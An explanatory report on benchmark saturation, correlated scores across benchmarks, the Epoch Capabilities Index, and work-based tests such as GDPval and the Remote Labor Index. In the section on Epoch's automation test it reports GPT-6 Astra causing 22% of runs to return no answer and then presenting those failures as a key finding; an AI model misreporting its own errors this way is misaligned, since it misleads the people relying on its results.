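A perfect model would lose a point on every question whose answer key is wrong. It would lose less, on average, on an unclear question, because it would sometimes pick the option marked correct. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, so a perfect model would score somewhere between 93.5% and 100%. The 92.3% that o1-preview scored in 2024 may already have been close to that maximum.

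Reviewers do not find every faulty question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistics on models' answers to select suspicious questions for an expert to check. The expert found 16 invalid questions that remained after an earlier revision. Some answer keys treated percentage growth or depreciation as a fixed amount each year.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. Stronger models normally match the key more often than weaker ones. When the key is wrong, the pattern tends to reverse, because stronger models more often find the true answer and lose the point. A language model, combining the verdicts of several others, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled.

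The method flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed. Land and Bikel did not confirm that the answer keys for these questions are wrong, since that takes specialist knowledge. If all six are wrong, a perfect model would score 97.0%, and GPT-6 Astra would be just over one question short of that. There are unlikely to be many more wrong keys. GPT-6 Astra disagrees with the key on only about seven questions, so it would have to match any further wrong keys, either by making the same mistake or by having memorised the answer.

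### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured how common saturation is. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and from highly cited papers, then kept 60 text-only ones with clear scoring rules and recent results. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin.

They compared the best score with the fifth best. R is the gap between the two scores divided by its standard error, and the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the scores were 99.2% and 98.2% and the index was 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team counts as high.

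That share depends heavily on the team's decision to calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. This kept a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it made the error much larger. With all 500 questions counted, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which the team classes as low. The team's checks show that using the full number of questions leaves the order of the benchmarks nearly the same but moves more than 80% of them into a different class. The index also doesn't measure how far scores are from the ceiling. LiveBench got 0.99 with top scores around 79%, which the team describes as stagnation. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

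Some features went with less saturation and others made little difference:

- **Age.** About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years had a high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend was not significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the team considered all features together.
- **Size.** The other consistent predictor was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. The index partly guarantees this result, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.
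- **Expert authors.** Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.
- **Private questions.** Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.
- **Answer format.** The 31 benchmarks with free answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed options.
- **Language.** Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

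Experts wrote GPQA's questions, but the benchmark still saturated. In the study's 2025 data, the top five models scored from 82.9% to 87.7% on Diamond. A year later, the top five on Vals AI's leaderboard were within two points of each other.

### Epoch's diagnosis

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the problem extends to the whole approach of building benchmarks from short, text-only, easily graded tasks at which experts beat models. It called GPQA "clearly saturated" and said the same of many other reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. Even on GraphWalks, a test with very long inputs, scores rose from below 40% to 80% with Claude Mythos.

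Epoch gives examples of dropping each part of the recipe:

- **Images.** Its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right.
- **Longer tasks.** A model could play many rounds of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering, to see whether it improves with practice as people do.
- **Answers that are hard to grade.** Judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked solutions from AI systems by the same criteria as those from students. Law reviews or short-story competitions could serve the same purpose.
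- **Tasks beyond human experts.** Testers can set unsolved mathematical problems if a program is able to check the solution.

Akhtar and colleagues' finding about answer format is compatible with the advice on grading, because a program can easily check many free-form answers, such as a number or a piece of code.

### Who can still use GPQA scores

The argument that GPQA Diamond is saturated is about the best models, and the test still separates the rest. Scores for the 138 models on Vals AI's leaderboard range from 95.5% down to 27%, which is close to chance. Among very cheap models, Ling 3.0 Flash scored 84.8% and GPT-5 Nano scored 63.4%. That gap is 21 points, and about eight would be significant at those scores.

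Comparing scores with prices can also be informative. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 91.7% at $0.20 per million input tokens, while Claude Opus 5 scored 93.4% at $5. Someone who needs only this kind of question answering has little reason to pay 25 times as much. The scores can also help people replace an old model or choose one small enough to run on their own hardware.

Liquid AI, a developer of small models, runs GPQA Diamond on compressed models, which store their internal numbers less precisely to save memory. It asks each of the 198 questions five times. Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing their answers question by question over repeated runs can reveal a much smaller loss of accuracy than it could between unrelated models.

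Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 but still runs it on new models. It no longer reports MMLU-Pro, so buyers who want to compare new small models on that test have to rely on other testers or the developers' own scores.

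## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A model that scores forty points higher than another on GPQA Diamond is usually better at most things, though a two-point gap may mean nothing. When a developer releases a stronger model, its scores on science, mathematics and coding tests tend to rise together. This is the best argument for headline scores, because if the tests mostly measure the same thing, a buyer can use whichever score is available and ignore the rest.

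Researchers describe this pattern as a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. A strong general factor would undermine the fourth premise of the case against headline scores, which is that a model's other abilities cannot be inferred from those scores.

### Rank correlation

A simple way to check whether two benchmarks agree is to rank the same models on both and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, squares it and adds up the results. For n models,

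ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose five models finish first to fifth on one test. On a second test, the third model comes first, the top two each drop a place, and the last two stay where they were. The squared differences in rank are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 6, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

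Epoch AI calculated this correlation for every pair in a set of benchmarks (it gives their number as 17 in one place and 15 in another), and the median was 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Pairs from different categories correlated nearly as strongly (median 0.68) as pairs from the same category (median 0.79).

Ranks suit this comparison because scores on different tests rise at different rates. Scores on one test may be close to the maximum while models are only starting to make progress on another. This makes the relationship between the scores nonlinear but does not change the order of the models.

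Two benchmarks with a correlation of about 0.7 can still rank different models first, as in the example above. The correlation for any one pair can also be unreliable, because Epoch AI required only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median across more than a hundred pairs is much better evidence.

### Principal components

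Correlations compare two benchmarks at a time, while principal component analysis (PCA) analyzes all of them together. It gives each benchmark a weight, multiplies each model's scores by the weights and adds them up to get one total per model. The first principal component is the weighted total that varies most between models. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could always increase the variation. Each later component is the weighted total that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

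If the benchmarks were unrelated, a model's good results on some would tend to cancel its bad results on others, and the totals would not differ much. If the scores rise together, the differences add up. In the simple case where K benchmarks are all on the same scale and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With four benchmarks, the first principal component explains 25% of the variance in standardized scores if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, and about 93% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. This share largely restates the average correlation, and interpreting it requires knowing the number of benchmarks.

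Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, found that the first component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight on it (0.30), followed by Aider polyglot (0.29), a test of editing code in several programming languages, and a set of mock competition math problems (0.28). SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, had a weight of 0.23. All the main weights were positive, so a model that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others.

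This makes GPQA Diamond the best single representative of the general factor in that data, but only narrowly. Its squared weight is 0.09, so it contributes 9% of the total, compared with 8% for Aider polyglot. The analysis required a score for every model on every benchmark, and many were missing. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which may have strengthened the general factor by making models look more alike than they are.

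*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a much larger first component, which explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests and HumanEval. In people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically explains 40% to 60%. The 90% isn't directly comparable with the half that Epoch's larger collection produced, because with only five benchmarks the first component would explain at least 20% even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The 19 models also ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1.

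### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension accounts for most of the variation, it should be possible to give each model one number and predict its scores from that. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

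score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, shaped like an S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much weaker models score near zero and much stronger ones near 100%, so the benchmark tells models apart best in the middle. The slope determines how wide that middle is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

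| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

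A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that reproduce the observed scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) connected around 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way. The original method minimized the squared errors. The index now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

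The formula also works in reverse. A single score s gives an estimate of capability,

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

and that estimate gives an expected score on every other benchmark. A model that scores 39% on WeirdML has an estimated ECI of 140, so it should score about 25% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI reports a very good match between the scores that the index predicts and the ones that models actually get. This is the case for headline scores in its most exact form, since one number does predict many others.

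The prediction gets worse as a test saturates. Near the ceiling the curve is almost flat, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated capability. If the logistic curve is right, the error in the estimate from a test of a given length is about two and a half times as large at a score of 96% as at 50%. The index mostly avoids this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. GPQA Diamond alone would have been a better guide to general capability in 2024 than it is now.

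Ho and colleagues themselves say that capturing a model's capabilities in one number is an over-simplification. The index also inherits the faults of the benchmarks it uses. Developers can train for particular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, which would make those models look better than they are. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its field.

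### How comparing models from different years inflates correlations

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so benchmark scores from models released over several years will correlate strongly, even when the benchmarks test abilities that have little to do with each other.

Suppose scores on two tests have a correlation of 0 among models from the same year, and the average score on each test rises by four within-year standard deviations the next year. If we pool equal numbers of models from the two years, the shared rise contributes a variance of 4 to each test (half the gap, squared), and the unrelated differences within each year contribute 1. The correlation in the pool is therefore 4/5, or 0.8.

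Epoch AI warns that the correlations it reports between benchmarks depend partly on which models each benchmark covers. METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

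The general factor may also partly reflect model size. Larger models do better on most tests, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor that standard factor analysis finds in language models' scores mostly reflects size rather than a general ability. Factor analysis was developed for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count.

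In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model instead, in which size affects several separate capabilities and these affect the scores, with some measurement error. It fit results from a public leaderboard of open models without a dominant factor. It also predicted results on tests left out of the fitting better than an earlier method based on model size and principal components. Scores still rise together, but these results mean that much of the agreement comes from comparing small models with large ones. That agreement helps a buyer choose between a small model and a large one, but not between two of similar size.

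### Range restriction among frontier models

Most buyers compare models released within the same few months. Scores on different benchmarks correlate less strongly within such a narrow group than across a wide range of models, an effect known as range restriction.

Suppose a headline score and the result on another test have a correlation of r across all models, and measure both in standard deviations. The other result is then r times the headline score, plus an unrelated part with a variance of 1 − r². If a buyer considers only models whose headline scores have a fraction u of the original spread, the predictable part shrinks with them. The unrelated part stays the same size. The correlation among those models is

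r′ = ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

With a fifth of the original spread, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.18 / √(0.0324 + 0.19), or about 0.38. The headline score accounts for 81% of the variation in the other result across all models, but only about 15% among the models the buyer is considering. A correlation of 0.73 falls to about 0.21.

A fifth is a plausible fraction. According to Epoch AI, o1-mini had an ECI of 136.6 in September 2024, and the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year. Two years later, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Those three models span four points, about a seventh of the gap between o1-mini and GPT-6 Astra.

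In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the unrelated part of the result has a standard deviation of 0.44 and the predictable part only 0.18. Two frontier models with nearly equal headline scores could therefore differ much more on the other test than a buyer would expect from those scores. Some of that difference would be noise in the test, which the buyer could safely ignore.

The calculation assumes that the unrelated part is equally large at every level of capability. It could be smaller among frontier models if their developers all train for the same abilities, or larger if they specialise. The result also depends heavily on the starting correlation. *The Metanym Game* reports a correlation of 0.982 between GPQA Diamond and its own test, which would still be about 0.72 with a fifth of the spread. A headline score that correlated this strongly with the ability a buyer needed would be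 useful even at the frontier.

A weak correlation among the ten best models does not show that two abilities are separate, because the range restriction formula predicts a weak correlation in such a group even if a strong general factor affects both abilities.

### Evidence for more than one dimension

Better evidence for separate abilities would be differences that follow a pattern, such as one developer's models doing well on the same kinds of test generation after generation. Epoch AI found something like this in its second principal component. These benchmarks had the largest weights:

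| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office tasks in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | predicts where a ball will fall in a picture | −0.28 |
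| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

A model with a high value on this component, named "Claudiness", is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

Analysts check whether a component is more than chance by comparing it with components from random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than the one from random data, but Claudiness was only borderline. The author took it seriously anyway because it matched Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding.

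Epoch AI also calculates versions of the ECI for single fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimate a model's capability using only its scores in one field, such as mathematics. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general index of 160. Because the method puts every field on the same scale as the general index, it can show where a model is unusually strong but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

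GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, and its mathematics index of 170 was a record. But Lee's software engineering scores are 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable 5.1. Someone who chose between them for coding by the general index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

Gaps of two or three points are small for this index, since the 90% intervals Epoch AI gives for o1 and o3 are each about three points wide. The values also change as new results come in. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, two points higher than in Lee's comparison and level with Gemini 4 Argon. The reversal between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 would be weak evidence on its own.

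Other Claude models have the same profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than expected from their general index. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics indices within one point of their general ones, a smaller gap than in earlier models.

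Krakauer looked for a change over time by repeating a principal component analysis on models from successive periods. It used only MMLU, HumanEval and two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

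The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that different developers' models improved together while developers were mainly making them bigger, and that reasoning models then pulled ahead on tests that reward long chains of reasoning, such as MATH, but not on tests of broad recall, such as MMLU.

The results fit that account, but the sample is too small to establish it, and Krakauer calls them provisional. With only four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are unrelated, and one unusual model can change the result substantially. Saturation is another possible explanation. By late 2024 the best models were near the maximum score on MMLU and GSM8K, so the remaining differences were small and noisy, and correlations would have fallen even if the models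 had not become more specialised.

A single number also cannot explain the scores of both people and models, because no one scale of difficulty fits both. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guess on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore gives four ability scores to each model and to each of nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models scored higher than every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability that covers GPQA, but the experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles.

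This version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-number version did. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The developers arrived at a single set of four abilities only after adding two assumptions, one about which groups of people are at least as good as others and one that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. Some of the evidence for separate abilities also comes from differences between people and models, which don't help someone choose between two models.

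A model's honesty about the limits of its knowledge may be another partly separate trait. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, while accuracy had risen only modestly.

### Deep and contingent explanations

A general factor describes a pattern in the scores without explaining it. Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to train for all of them.

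Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that a general intelligence caused this. Godfrey Thomson replied that the correlations could arise without any single ability if each test drew on many small processes and different tests shared some of them. As Krakauer points out, both sides can accept the statistical factor and disagree only about its cause. For language models, other possible causes include size and the large amount of training text that different developers' models share.

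The two explanations predict nearly the same benchmark scores, because benchmarks mostly test abilities that developers care about. They differ on abilities that nobody has tested or trained for, such as deciphering the record-keeping conventions of one small archive. A model with a higher GPQA score should also be better at that task if the general factor reflects a deep underlying ability. If the factor instead depends on what developers choose to train for, the score would be little help in predicting performance on the task unless the training happened to cover something similar. Under either explanation, a buyer with a common use, such as writing ordinary software, could rely on the general factor as long as developers kept training for that use.

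AI has produced examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict words in loosely selected web text and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, because such data would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. Even that is inconclusive, since training on one industry's tasks might also improve a model's performance in others.

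The most direct test would be to see whether the general factor predicts results on a task that is unusual for language models and absent from their training data. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Publicity also distorts the sample, because benchmarks that top models fail attract more attention than those on which the models do as well as expected.

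Two recent tests with games show how hard the results are to interpret. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle. Low scores alone don't favour the contingent explanation, because the result would fit the deep one if the models with the highest general capability also struggled least. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. That would support the deep explanation if no developer had trained its models on the game or similar ones, but developers have not published enough about their training for outsiders to check.

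Developers could run a cleaner experiment by training copies of one model on different fields and testing each copy on all the others. Because the copies would start out identical, differences in size or release date could not produce the result. If a copy trained only on software also improved at chemistry, law and unfamiliar games, the general factor would reflect an underlying ability shared across fields. If each copy improved only in its own field, that would suggest scores rise together because developers train their models on many fields.

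## Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

A general factor in benchmark scores would matter most to a buyer if it also predicted how useful a model would be in the buyer's own work. Researchers measure usefulness in four ways, and a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

### Four measures of usefulness

A law firm that wants to know whether a model summarises contracts well could show its lawyers two summaries of the same contract and let them vote for the one they prefer. Preference votes capture qualities that are hard to write down, such as a readable tone. But a lawyer who hasn't read the contract won't notice a missing clause, so a polished summary can beat a more accurate one.

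The firm could instead ask a senior lawyer to grade each summary against the contract. Expert grading should catch the missing clause, but the grade depends on whose contracts and standards the firm uses. The grade also doesn't measure how long someone spends correcting the summary.

A firm could test whether a model saves time by randomly choosing which contracts its staff may summarise with the model, then comparing the hours spent. Those hours would include the time staff spend writing prompts, waiting for the output and checking it. Such field experiments tend to be slow and small, and newer tools are often available by the time the results come out.

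The firm could also look at economic results such as its costs and profits. It ultimately cares about these, but they also depend on prices, competitors and how the firm reorganised its work, so it can't easily credit a change to the model. Figures for a whole economy have measurement problems too. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value from chip designers without their own factories, mainly Nvidia.

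### Benchmark scores and preference votes

The most detailed comparison of benchmark scores with human ratings covers only four models. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 Chat at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They paid 2,104 people to compare each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, with at least three people judging each pair. The replies came from 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, including requests for a minestrone recipe and for a friendlier version of a message about a stolen parking space.

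The team correlated these ratings with results on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. At the broadest level, the correlations were strongly positive. Several MMLU subjects, including nutrition, sociology and college computer science, were among the best predictors. The exceptions were language assistance and open question answering, which were uncorrelated with most benchmarks, and safety and adversarial prompts, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings.

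With only four models, even a strong correlation is weak evidence. If two sets of scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely for a sample of four. A correlation above 0.8 would occur by chance one time in ten, and it has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Having 160 benchmarks helps less than it seems, because they all compare the same four models, which differ mainly in size.

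A table of correlations based on four models can't have more than three dimensions, because calculating a correlation removes each benchmark's average and leaves only three independent numbers per benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that three dimensions fully describe their table therefore follows from the small sample, though they interpret the dimensions as a general ability plus some subtler factors.

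The team also predicted each model's ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but the team warns against reading much into them. The study supports the modest conclusion that people preferred the larger models in one family, which also scored higher on MMLU.

People voting on current models don't always prefer the newer one. In a spring 2026 ranking by Scale Labs, based on people's choices during ordinary use, a chat version of GPT-5.2 scored 1,070 and tied for first place. The newer GPT-5.5, running at medium reasoning effort, scored 1,053. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the older model would win about 52% of direct comparisons. This small preference could reflect the chat version's manner more than the quality of its answers.

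### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

Expert grading avoids some of the problems with votes. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best AI agents to do his job, and they failed every task he gave them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) published a larger version of this test in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six leading models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools.

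Epoch graded each result against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

The models may have met the easier requirements first, so the 65% figure doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the test if a person had submitted it.

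The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Graders again marked the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models met the lower standard Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

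Mollick (2026) reached a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using Fable 5.2 before its release. He judged the model often as good as an expert but well behind people in parts of many tasks, and wrote that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explained this unevenness.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were two points apart on the ECI in Lee's comparison, and they tied on a test of Epoch's own work. A month later, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the ECI but were 17 points apart on the work test.

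The strength of the evidence from the 17-point gap depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of rubric items, because one misunderstanding can make a model miss several items on the same task. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With five tasks, the standard error of the average gap is 20/√5, or about 9 points, and a lead would need to be 25 points to be statistically significant. With twenty tasks, a lead of just over 9 points would be enough.

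More tasks of the same kind wouldn't show which model suits a hospital or a building firm. Epoch's rubrics also reflect its own taste. For example, its staff prefer a clean, simple chart, but another organisation might want more information. The result is most relevant to organisations that do similar research and writing.

### A work test with the opposite order

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialist suppliers and cover 11 fields in which the firm expects the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. If every task were pass or fail and we treated the two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.8 points,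 so the three-point lead could be luck.

The scores also depend on how SemiAnalysis treats refusals. Both models have safety filters that block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and SemiAnalysis counts a blocked task as a failure. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second leaderboard that leaves out those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They say either version could be the "correct" one, and an OpenAI model leads both. A biology company should prefer the version that counts refusals because it can't use a model that won't attempt the work, but a law firm has no reason to care about refusals in those fields.

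Kan and colleagues report that people on social media were praising Gemini 4 Neon and criticising GPT-6.2 Astra, although Neon scored only 10.1% on GDPx. They think such opinions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, and they call OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant. That could explain why votes differ from the results of graded work, but unpleasantness also matters to someone who uses a model all day.

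### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of jobs than Epoch's test, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts compared a model's finished work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The model's score is the share of tasks on which they rated its work at least as good as the professional's.

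Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, from September 2025, with 47.6% on 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GPT-5 was a close second and stood out for its specialist knowledge. The models did the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than the experts, but that comparison counts only computing time and fees, not the human work of instructing the model and checking its output.

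Results varied by occupation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude matched or beat professionals on tasks that make up much of the work of grants managers, software developers and editors.

By 2026, leading models scored around 85% on the public tasks. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, ran several of them on its own held-out extension of the benchmark as well:

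| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's held-out tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first on the held-out ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.2, so for these models the public score did not predict the held-out one. Training on the public tasks, or on similar ones, could explain the drops. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, which would lower every score, but that alone would not explain why Fable 5's score fell so much less than the others'. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private, expert-written tests are necessary.

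GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. In a February 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham say they expect progress on benchmarks like it to accompany economic usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, a month after GDPval. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, from architecture to game development, and professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project. The Decoder reports that 358 freelancers supplied the projects, at a combined price of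 $144,000.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version, judging as a client would when deciding whether to accept the work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Scale AI calculated that it would have earned $1,720, or under $300 per successful project. The average project price was $600, so the agent succeeded mostly on cheaper work. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were too poor for a client to accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as truncated videos and empty folders.

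Newer models do much better. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results from mid-2026, with the previous leader for comparison:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (previous leader) | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Part of the rise comes from a better setup. The newer agents could click and type in more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per word. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, while the 18-project gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 probably isn't.

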